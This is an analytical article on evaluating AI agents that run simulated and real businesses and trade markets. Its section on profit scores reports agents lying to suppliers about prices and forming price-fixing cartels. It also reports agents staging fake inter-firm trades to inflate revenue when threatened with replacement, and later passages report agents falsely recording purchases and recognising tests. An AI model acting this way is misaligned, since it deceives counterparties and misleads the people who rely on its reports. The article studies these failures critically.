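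For comparison, Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that doesn't use a language model. It offers three plans at $12, $25 and $55 a month and focuses on one customer group. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. It does no market research and never negotiates. The program finished with $15.76 million, more than any of the AI models.

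The comparison isn't quite fair to the models. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the program on seed 42 and reported the best one, whereas each model had three attempts. The program also takes the best advertising channel for its group from the simulator's table, which the agents can't access. So a simple plan can earn $15.76 million in this market, but a simple program might not find that plan without help. A fairer test would choose the version using some seeds and score it on others.

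The estimated maximum of $2.2 billion is much less certain. Chen and colleagues assumed that a company could win and keep every customer in all 26 groups at the highest price each would pay. After costs, this came to about $4.5 billion, which they multiplied by 0.49 to allow for delays, difficult negotiations and unresolved complaints. They describe the result as an approximate measure of headroom. No player has shown that even a tenth of this maximum is possible, so Fable 5's result of 0.6% is hard to interpret.

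Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. The standard harness in CEO-Bench clears the agent's history every simulated week and keeps only the instructions and a notes file that the agent can edit. When Chen and colleagues instead ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two AI coding programs, the agents took far fewer actions per day and earned less than in the standard harness. The researchers suspect that these programs' built-in instructions focus too much on software engineering.

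The published scores have also changed a lot. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported earlier results of $47.15 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5. All three beat the simple program, whose score has not changed. In the revised table, GPT-5.5 has $33,260. Luck, a different harness or changes to the rules could each explain the drop. One of the earlier Fable 5 runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and the other two sent some requests to Opus 4.8 instead.

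A simple program beat every model tested on CEO-Bench, the newest of which were Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No results for newer models appear to be public as of early December 2026.

### Human players and more runs

*MerchantBench* compares AI with people who played the same game. It simulates an online shop for 365 days, using 98,843 real product records. It tested eight models with two harnesses in 48 runs, three per combination. The best combination ended with 27.3% of the human players' average final assets. Some agents gradually stopped acting, failed to respond to delayed feedback such as refunds, or wrote wrong assumptions into their notes and then relied on them.

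This is better evidence than an estimate of what a good human could do, but how to interpret it depends on who the players were and how much they had practised. An experienced merchant may do much better than a student who is new to the game. Comparing final assets can also make the AI look closer to humans than it is, because final assets normally include the starting money. If that money made up a tenth of the human average, the best AI's profit would be only about 19% of the human profit.

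Other simulators offer stronger evidence about how the models compare. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models each run an international wholesale shop ten times, starting with $80,000. Average final wealth ranged from $20,856 for MiniMax M2.5 to $188,488 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 51% of all runs lost money. Pan and colleagues also designed their own strategies, using only information that the models could see. The best strategy reached $436,195, more than twice the top model's average.

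The researchers put the reliability of a ten-run average at 0.944. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that implies a reliability of about 0.63 for a single run, 0.83 for an average of three and 0.89 for an average of five. They also compared rankings based on separate sets of five runs, which correlated at 0.898, close to the formula's prediction.

The wide range of models raises these figures, so three runs may still be too few to rank the top three models. All ten runs also used the same simulated world, so they leave out the luck of being in one market rather than another.

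In *YC-Bench*, He, Jain and colleagues (2026) varied the simulated world by running each of 12 models on three seeds and averaging the results. Each model started with $200,000 and ran a small technology firm for a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with $1.27 million, followed by GLM-5 with $1.21 million at about an eleventh of the running cost. The task is hard partly because roughly a third of the contracts on offer come from dishonest clients, who increase the amount of work after the agent has accepted. The agent can recognise these clients only by their record of failed projects. It sees only its last 20 turns, so it will probably accept their contracts again unless it writes their names in its notes.

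### Realism and repeatability

In YC-Bench, the same action in the same situation always has the same result. This makes it easy to find out why a company failed, but the simulated world is much simpler than the real one. The company can't hire or fire anyone, and dishonest clients all cheat in the same way. Adding chance, competitors and conversation makes a simulator more realistic but makes its results harder to repeat and explain.

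CEO-Bench tries to combine chance with repeatability by using a separate source of random numbers for each part of the market. Given the same seed, for example, market research always reveals new customer groups in the same order, whatever the agent does elsewhere. Business Arena uses real Alibaba listings for its products, suppliers and prices. It also lets evaluators save a company's state at any point, along with the agent's files and memory, and have several models continue from there. An evaluator could give ten models the same shop on the day it runs out of cash and see which ones rescue it.

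Suppliers are difficult to simulate because negotiation requires someone to talk to. In Vending-Bench a language model plays the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues object that such a supplier can reward an agent for promises that no real business would believe. Their CEO-Bench uses fixed rules for almost everything, which prevents an agent from making a profit through persuasion alone. But real suppliers respond to persuasion, and fixed rules can have their own weaknesses.

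Large customers in CEO-Bench, for instance, make offers that rise towards a private maximum. If the maximum is $100 and each new offer halves the remaining gap, a first offer of $60 is followed by offers of $80, $90 and $95. An agent that notices the pattern can keep refusing offers, as long as it accepts one before the customer gives up. A human buyer might get annoyed or lie about the maximum.

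*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a market of independent firms. Six AI agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 days, and each tries to earn as much as it can. The model being tested runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms. The eight models tested include some from autumn 2026. Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 on average over three runs, GPT-6 Astra earned $14,369 and Claude Opus 5.5 earned $5,577. A simple rule-based roaster earned $3,163, which was more than three of the eight models did.

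The gap between the two leaders is well within the range of chance, as Sonnet's results had a standard deviation of $3,541. Sonnet was also trading mostly with copies of itself, which may have helped or hurt it. Its main advantage was cheaper coffee beans, which it got by bargaining harder with the farms. It paid about $4 a kilogram, while the other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues point out that this profit came largely at the farms' expense. A model can therefore top such a ranking without making the market as a whole richer.

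### What a profit score rewards

Vending-Bench scores agents only on their bank balance, and many of them lie to increase it. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

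Some agents also fix prices. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it also broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price-fixing in the Arena. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

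Better behaviour has sometimes come with lower profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models, but Opus 4.8 earned much less than they did. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in the Arena, and it earned less than Opus 5 when playing alone. Refusing to join cartels can't explain those lower solo profits, because an agent playing alone has no rivals to collude with. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. Dishonesty evidently isn't necessary for a high profit, though it may still raise the profits of the models that use it.

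Astra behaved differently in CoffeeBench. When the agents simply tried to maximise profit, none being tested traded with the rival roaster. Sugiura and colleagues then told both roasters to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or be replaced, and let Astra run one. Astra proposed that the roasters sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, with payment due in 90 days, so each would record $30,000 of revenue without being any better off. When another copy of Astra ran the rival roaster, the two made such a trade in all three runs. As the rival, Kimi K3.1 Pro also agreed in all three runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in two, but Sonnet 5.5 always refused.

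A profit target led to a similar trick. One roaster sold a kilogram of beans for $12,000. The beans had cost $7, so it recorded a profit of $11,993. It then bought another kilogram from its rival for $12,000. That purchase didn't reduce its profit, because accountants treat unsold goods as an asset rather than an expense. The rival's books showed the same improvement.

Sugiura and colleagues largely prevented this by changing the accounting rule to value leftover stock at recent market prices. Two copies of Astra then made such trades in one run out of three instead of all three. But the agents found another way to raise their recorded profit. Near the end, they stopped selling the more expensive coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the new rule accepted. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either warning of an audit or prohibiting fraud, stopped the trades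 at inflated prices.

A profit score therefore has to include the costs of misconduct if it is to measure business ability. Business Arena fines agents for trading without the required permits, and MiniMax M2.5 paid an average of $51,750 in fines per run. Pan and colleagues also checked whether obvious shortcuts would work. Extreme markups, for example, earned about $50,000 less than prices that covered all costs, and generic replies to customers earned less than sensible ones. Such checks can rule out tricks the designers think of, but CoffeeBench shows that agents may find others.

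### From simulated to real profit

There is no evidence yet from any of these simulators that models which earn more in simulation also earn more in reality. Business Arena uses real listings, which makes its starting conditions more believable, but its simulated customers may still not respond to prices as real ones would. Researchers could check a simulator by entering the past prices and advertising of real shops and comparing the simulated sales with the actual ones. They could also give the same ten models both a simulated and a real shop and see whether the rankings agree. Pan and colleagues argue that live businesses are a poor first test, because mistakes waste real money and market conditions never repeat. That is a good reason to begin with a simulator, but its results still need to be compared with those of real businesses.

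Models rank differently in different simulators. On Vending-Bench 2, Fable 5 averaged about $5,700, roughly half as much as Opus 4.7. On CEO-Bench, Fable 5's best run ended with $12.63 million, while Opus 4.7 lost more than 90% of its starting money even in its best run. Opus 4.8 came third on CEO-Bench, but Pan and colleagues describe it as good at customer service and weak at business overall. Best-of-three scores explain some of these differences, and the simulated businesses also require different skills. A high score in one simulator is weak evidence of how a model will do in another, and a real company probably differs more from each simulator than the simulators differ from one another.

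Models may also behave differently because they recognise the test. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 remembered from the paper on Vending-Bench that each product has a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. Recognising the test seems to have lowered the score here, but a model that used remembered details could earn far more than it would in an unfamiliar market.

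A more realistic test is to have AI run a business with real customers, such as a physical shop or a website. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think of their own business ideas and compete to make the most real profit. The fifteen businesses on its page include a same-day printer of funeral programmes and a translation service. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742, and none had made a profit. Most new businesses lose money at first, and these agents also had to find an idea that people would pay for, so the losses don't prove that simulated profits are meaningless. The five businesses with the smallest losses had made no sales, so at this stage a ranking by profit mainly rewards agents for spending little.

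## Real shops run by AI

In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had an AI agent run a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the trial Project Vend. Andon Labs has since given other agents a store and a café to run. These businesses take in real money, but each is a single case, and people do much of the work.

### A fridge in the office

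The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. An agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran it for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered real customers on Slack, the office's chat system. It could also search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its email tool couldn't send real emails.

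Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell anything harmful, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, it only promised to keep the request in mind, although the cans cost $15 online. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a fridge where employees could get the same drink free. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and selling them for less than it had paid caused its largest loss. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

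On 31 March the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and claimed to have signed a contract at the Simpsons' home address. The next day it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. One breakdown in one month shows that an agent can fail this way, but gives almost no information about how often.

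Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a shop, but thought that better tools and instructions could fix many of the mistakes.

### More machines, more agents

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes several changes to the shop. Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7. The agent could now use a web browser, keep customer records, collect payment before ordering, and see what it had paid for each item. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before promising anything. One new agent designed T-shirts and other branded goods, and another, called Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set sales targets. The business grew to four machines, two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

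Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as this phase went on. Anthropic also charts the combined profit of all locations, but that total can grow just because there are more machines. The agents' own figures aren't reliable. In one message, Seymour Cash reported $2,649.20 of revenue towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and put the gap at $12,287.25, when it was actually $12,350.80.

After Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But the fall in discounts is misleading on its own, because refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Seymour Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of its chief executive.

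### Which change helped?

Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to the mandatory price and delivery checks. Other changes had nothing to do with the agents. Employees had begun to tire of pushing for discounts, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to sell some tungsten cubes at a profit. A newer model may also have helped, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much.

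To separate the effect of the model from that of its tools, Anthropic would have needed to test all four combinations of old and new models with old and new tools. The table gives invented weekly profits per machine.

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | −$60 | $20 |
| New model | −$30 | $90 |

Replacing both the old model and the old tools brings an improvement of $150, most of which comes from the tools. The new tools add $80 with the old model and $120 with the new one, because the new model makes better use of them. The new model adds $30 with the old tools and $70 with the new ones. Someone who sees only the results from before and after both changes might credit the whole $150 to the model.

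All four combinations would have to run at the same time, on machines assigned at random, so that bored customers or a new etching machine affected them equally. Anthropic came closest to this when it let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the earlier and later setups. But the setups differed in several ways, so even if one had clearly done better, the test would not have shown which change mattered. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

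### A store and a café

By 2026 Andon Labs considered vending machines too easy. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that he didn't think humans could do much better, but he didn't cite a machine run by a person for comparison (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, on a three-year lease. SFist (2026) reports that an agent called Luna had to spend less than $100,000 and make a profit, though the founders didn't expect the business to be lucrative. Luna hired staff but failed to schedule any for the opening day. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

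Petersson (2026) gives results from 4 March to 22 June in *Vending-Bench*, a talk about the company's real and simulated businesses. The store made 512 sales worth $17,194, or about $34 each. The fees for running the models came to $15,744, or about $31 per sale, though some of that was spent preparing the store before it opened. The remaining $1,450 had to cover stock, rent and two full-time workers. Ten weeks of their wages at $20 an hour would be $16,000. The store's bank balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612. By September it was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the model fees, according to an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot. Three versions of Claude had run the store by June, so even its own early and late results aren't directly comparable.

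The café opened in Stockholm on 18 April, according to Business Today (2026). Its agent, Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, arranged electricity, permits and accounts with wholesalers, and hired baristas. It was worse at ordering supplies. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists orders for 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. A member of Andon Labs' staff suggested that the agent lost track of old orders once they dropped out of the text it could process. Mona also bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

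Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 around the beginning of June, and the losses seemed to slow. But newspaper coverage had drawn unusual crowds in the first weeks, when Gemini ran the café, and Petersson warns that this makes the two models hard to compare. The café still wasn't profitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the model fees equalled or exceeded the takings. At $8 each, ten sales would bring in $80, which wouldn't pay one barista for a day.

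### What counts as profit

The café's loss depends on what counts as a cost. By mid-May it had used over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, according to Landymore, but Petersson puts its loss by early June at about $6,000. He leaves out fixed costs and subtracts $9,000 of sales from the roughly $15,000 paid to suppliers.

The office shop had similar gaps in its accounts. The published part of its instructions mentions an hourly fee for physical work, but no rent and no charge for running the model. The following invented example shows one month's results for an AI-run vending machine.

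| Item | Amount | Profit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $2,000 | |
| Cost of goods | −$1,200 | $800 |
| Model fees | −$250 | $550 |
| Restocking, 12 hours at $25 | −$300 | $250 |
| Staff time correcting the agent, 6 hours at $60 | −$360 | −$110 |
| Rent | −$150 | −$260 |

The owner could truthfully report a profit of $800 or a loss of $260.

Unusual customers also make the results harder to interpret. Suppose that $300 of the goods went to people who enjoyed tricking an AI into giving them things. This might not happen in an ordinary office, and without it the loss would become a profit of $40. But if a quarter of the sales also came from people who bought something only because an AI ran the shop, removing those sales would reduce revenue by $500 and the cost of goods by $225, leaving the machine with a loss of $235. *On Running a Real Business*, a post that the store's agent wrote 13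 days after the opening, warned that novelty "brings people in once".

An evaluator comparing managers can ignore rent and restocking, which cost the same whoever is in charge. In the example, the AI's management costs $610 in model fees and staff time. A person who needed 15 hours a month at $40 an hour would cost $600, so if both produced the same sales, neither would be clearly better. The AI could lose money and still be as good a manager as a person if nobody could make a profit at that location.

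Andon Labs, the shop's owner, mainly tests models for AI developers, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Publicity from the shop may also bring in clients for that business, even if the shop sells little. The company therefore has a reason to keep a loss-making shop open, so the shop's survival is weak evidence that the agent manages it well.

AI-run shops can also burden people outside the business. Mona, the AI running a Stockholm cafe, applied to the police for outdoor seating with a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen. The developer Simon Willison objects to experiments that waste the time of officials and suppliers who never agreed to take part, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*.

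### Losses that people prevented

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven AI-run vending machines with total sales of just over $14,000. None had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from the company's staff. The largest omission from these results may be the losses that staff prevented by stopping bad deals.

In one case an agent started a "happy hour" and sold everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost $493,345, against $40 of revenue. This cost was about 35 times the sales of all seven machines. After someone questioned the plan, the agent asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders, so almost none of the cost appears as a loss.

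In another case, customers copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and got an agent to agree to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. A person still had to approve each purchase, and nobody placed the order.

The reported profits therefore reflect the decisions of both the agent and its supervisors. An evaluator could publish the actual profit alongside an estimate of what it would have been if supervisors hadn't blocked any of the agent's decisions. The estimate is less precise, because a careless agent might have gone bankrupt after its first terrible deal and never made the others. But without it, an agent that needs supervisors to step in every week can look as good as one that needs no help.

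The staff at Andon Market also make some decisions themselves. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back, to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended, but he still called it a decent manager. In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

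### Problems nobody would have simulated

Real customers create situations that a simulator's designer is unlikely to think of. An Anthropic engineer offered Claudius a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to agree until another employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire him as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee called Mihir was the company's new chief executive, after a vote meant only to choose a name for the agent in that role.

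People who work in AI caused many of these problems by deliberately looking for weaknesses. Andon Labs counted several such attempts a day at most sites and accepts that they make the trials less realistic. The trials are a good way to find faults, but they give a poor estimate of what an agent would earn from ordinary customers, such as patients in a dentist's waiting room.

Resistance to tricks is also weak evidence of how well an agent does the rest of the job. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for the event. It rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery and refused to buy firearms. But it lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before, though the goods arrived just in time. Lichtenberg reports that Petersson thinks such agents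 do well with one task but struggle with a hundred at once.

Agents may also treat real customers differently from simulated ones. In a Vending-Bench run, Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a refund because the customer was only part of the simulation. This doesn't show whether it would cheat a real person. A real shop can provide evidence of that if the agent believes its customers are real.

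### No second copy of the café

The losses alone don't show that Luna or Mona manages badly. A fair test would give a person the same lease, budget and staff. Andon Labs would need another building on the same street to do that, and comparing just two shops would still prove little.

Vending machines make the comparison much easier. An evaluator could have a person run one through the same Slack account, without telling customers who was in charge, and switch between the person and the AI in a random order. Suppose that weekly profit has a standard deviation of $150 and the true difference between the managers is $100. With the usual 5% error and 80% power, the number of weeks needed under each manager is approximately

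n = 7.85 × 2 × 150² / 100² ≈ 35

Four machines could provide these 70 weeks of trading in about four months. In practice the test would take longer, because each new manager inherits the last one's stock, prices and reputation, so the first week after each switch may have to be left out.

Andon Labs hopes to get more cases through Pion, a platform it announced in September 2026 that lets other people hand their businesses to its agents. More businesses would reduce the role of luck, but owners who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Solving that problem would require assigning the agent at random, as some trials do with advice for human founders.

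### Replaying a real decision

Andon Labs also wants to turn the records of its businesses into repeatable tests. Petersson describes a method in which the evaluator picks a moment in a real business's history and copies everything the agent had at that point, such as its messages and notes. The copy then continues in a simulation, while the real business carries on undisturbed. The evaluator can make many copies, so different models can face the same situation repeatedly.

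The company tried this with an incident at one of its AI-run radio stations. A listener had asked for "Erika", a marching song associated with the Nazi army, and an agent based on Gemini had played it. Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. In some trials Gemini's output mentioned the song's history and the need for care, but the model played it anyway.

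Twenty-five trials are enough to separate these models, but not to rule out rare failures. A model that refuses in all 25 could still play the song in up to 11% of cases, at 95% confidence. All the trials start from one request at one station, so they measure how consistently a model handles that request rather than how it handles offensive requests in general.

Petersson reports that agents are much less likely to recognise a simulation when it begins with a real history, especially in the first few turns. In his talk, he asked a copy of the store's agent whether it was in a simulation, and it replied that it ran a very real store. The reply is only weak evidence of what the model had detected. The effect probably fades as simulated customers replace real ones, so starting with a real history would work better for testing single decisions than a year of trading.

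A replay also works best when the evaluator already knows the right answer. The evaluator could give several models the $100 offer for Irn-Bru, or the message from a café customer who claimed a 99% discount. Gemini told that customer to mention the discount at the till. Other decisions are harder to score. When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it concluded from past sales that the hours were ideal because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time. A replay could show which models notice this mistake, but not whether opening in the evening would be profitable, because the records contain no evening customers. To find that out, the café would have to stay open on some evenings and count the customers.

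## Trading: real-money contests and replayed market history

Evaluators can test AI traders both with real money and on replays of past markets. Replays are possible because market prices show what almost any small trade would have earned, whether or not anyone made it. A business such as a café is harder to replay because its records don't show what it would have earned with different opening hours.

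In autumn 2025 the startup Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, giving six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for about 17 days. According to Nof1's founder, the final balances ranged from $4,126 to $12,231.

### Seventeen days of crypto

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, trading volumes and technical indicators for six coins, along with the state of its own account, but no news. It could bet on a price rising or falling, keep its position or close it. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that allow leverage, which means taking a position several times larger than the money behind it. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the leverage limit as 20 times.

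The table compares balances recorded during the contest with two versions of the final result. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* uses the founder's figures, and Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* lists each model's profit or loss.

| Model | During the contest | Final (ForkLog) | Final (Benzinga) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | not known | $12,231 | $12,232 |
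| DeepSeek V3.1 | $14,600 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $12,296 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,743 | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | over $11,400 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $2,500 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

The two versions have the same winner, runner-up and last place, but different balances for the other four. Sina's percentages match Benzinga's. The founder's figures may come from a slightly different moment, which can change the balances a lot when positions are so large.

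The ranking changed considerably during the contest, so the winner depended on when it ended. According to Finbold's *Which AI trades crypto best* (2025), DeepSeek and Grok were leading around 20 October, each with a gain of more than 14%. Grok later lost about half its money. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* reports that DeepSeek was up 46% and GPT-5 was down 75% at an undated point in the contest.

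On 19 October, Claude had $10,259 in its account and bought about $67,000 worth of bitcoin. Bitcoin rose 2.6% in less than 16 hours, which added $1,756, or 17%, to the account. Gains on other coins brought the balance to $12,296. Two weeks later, Claude had lost at least 30% of its starting money.

During those 16 hours the model reconsidered the trade 443 times and kept it each time. These decisions amount to one bet on bitcoin, so counting model calls would greatly overstate how much evidence the contest produced. Claude made only 38 trades in the whole season, according to Benzinga, and Gemini made 238.

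Nof1 warned in advance that early success might be luck and that the contest was too short to name a best trader. The rankings had also varied between its trial runs. Small changes to the instructions had large effects. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even though the instructions explained the order. The models' stated confidence seemed unrelated to their results.

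SUI Group, an investor in Nof1, describes Alpha Arena as a test of whether AI can generate "alpha", the part of a return that doesn't come from the market. But Sina points out that the first season had no comparison with holding bitcoin. Without one, nobody can tell how much of Qwen's 22% return came from its choices.

### Thirty-two accounts

Nof1 ran a second contest, Season 1.5, for about two weeks from 20 November 2025. Eight models traded tokens that follow the prices of American technology shares. Each model had four $10,000 accounts: one with no extra rules, one that required strict limits on losses, one that showed the model how its rivals were doing, and one that allowed more leverage.

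The 32 accounts lost about a third of their combined $320,000, and only six made a profit, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 had the best result, a gain of 34.59% in the account where it had access to its rivals' performance. Sina reports that it gained 12.11% across all four of its accounts, so the other three must have averaged less than 5%.

Grok made 158 trades in its best account, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same conditions. If each trade cost 0.03% of the account, trading would use up about 5% of Grok's money and about 35% of Qwen's. Qwen had won the first season with only 43 trades, and a model that behaves so differently in two contests has no single trading ability that a leaderboard could measure.

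Sina reported in late November 2026 that Season 2 had not begun. Nof1 plans a longer contest and wants to compare the models with simple strategies, including buying and holding.

### How long a record has to be

Investors often judge traders by the Sharpe ratio, which divides return by risk:

Sharpe ratio = average yearly return above cash / standard deviation of that yearly return

A fund that beats cash by 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. After T years, the standard error of its average return is 10% / √T. The t-statistic is the average divided by its standard error, which gives approximately

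t = Sharpe ratio × √T

Researchers usually treat a result as significant when t reaches about 2. A Sharpe ratio of 0.5 takes 16 years to reach that threshold, because 0.5 × √16 = 2. A fund with a true ratio of 0.5 has only an even chance of reaching it in that time, since luck may have pushed its record up or down. The table also shows how long a trader needs for an 80% chance.

| True Sharpe ratio | Years for an even chance of t = 2 | Years for an 80% chance |
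|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 31 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

A 17-day contest lasts about 0.047 years, so a model would need a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 9.3 to reach t = 2. Recording its balance every minute wouldn't help, because each return would be much noisier relative to its size, which would cancel out the benefit of having more returns.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured this uncertainty in 26 AI trading records of about a year each. The 95% range for a record's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 units wide, close to the formula's prediction of 3.92 (2 × 1.96). For a record with a ratio of 1, the range would typically run from about −1 to 3, so the trader could be anywhere from very bad to exceptional.

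The formula assumes that returns are roughly bell-shaped and independent. A strategy that makes small, steady gains and occasionally loses everything breaks this assumption. Its Sharpe ratio looks excellent until the first such loss, which a short record probably won't include.

### The best of ten traders without skill

Suppose ten traders have no skill, and each one's yearly return above cash is drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 20%. The best of the ten will beat cash by about 31% on average, which is a Sharpe ratio of 1.54. That trader's expected return next year is still no higher than the return on cash.

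| Traders without skill | Average Sharpe ratio of the best after one year | Chance that at least one reaches t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 32 | 2.1 | 52% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 90% |

Luck alone can produce a higher annualized Sharpe ratio in a shorter contest. After 17 days, the best of only six traders without skill would have an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 5.9 on average. These figures assume that the traders' results are independent. In a real contest they all trade the same few assets, so 32 accounts amount to fewer than 32 independent chances of a lucky result.

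An evaluator can correct for selection if somebody recorded how many strategies were tried. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI traders, recommends the deflated Sharpe ratio, which makes this correction. None of the studies it reviewed reports this ratio.

The median model's result is harder to inflate than the winner's. ThinkAdvisor cites the blog Flat Circle, which followed 11 AI trading contests. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. If each of six models had a 30% chance of a profit, 88% of contests would still have at least one profitable model.

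### Alpha and beta

A trader can also do well simply by owning shares while the market rises. To remove this effect, evaluators compare the trader's daily returns with the market's and fit the equation

return − cash = alpha + beta × (market return − cash) + noise

Beta measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. Alpha is the average return left after accounting for that movement.

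A trader can beat the market and still have negative alpha. Suppose a trader earns 22% in a year when the market earns 20% and cash earns 4%. If the portfolio's beta is 1.25, it should have earned 1.25 × 16% = 20% above cash, or 24% in total, so alpha is −2%. An investor could have done better by borrowing a little money and putting it in an index fund along with their own.

The same calculation can make a good result in a falling market look ordinary. If the market loses 20%, an investor who keeps half their money in cash loses only about 10%, even if their shares do no better than the market.

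Portfolios can also lean towards certain styles, such as small companies or recent winners, and stocks of the same style do well or badly together. Evaluators add these styles to the equation as further factors. Alpha therefore depends on which factors the equation includes, and adding more usually reduces it.

### Ninety-one runs in three markets

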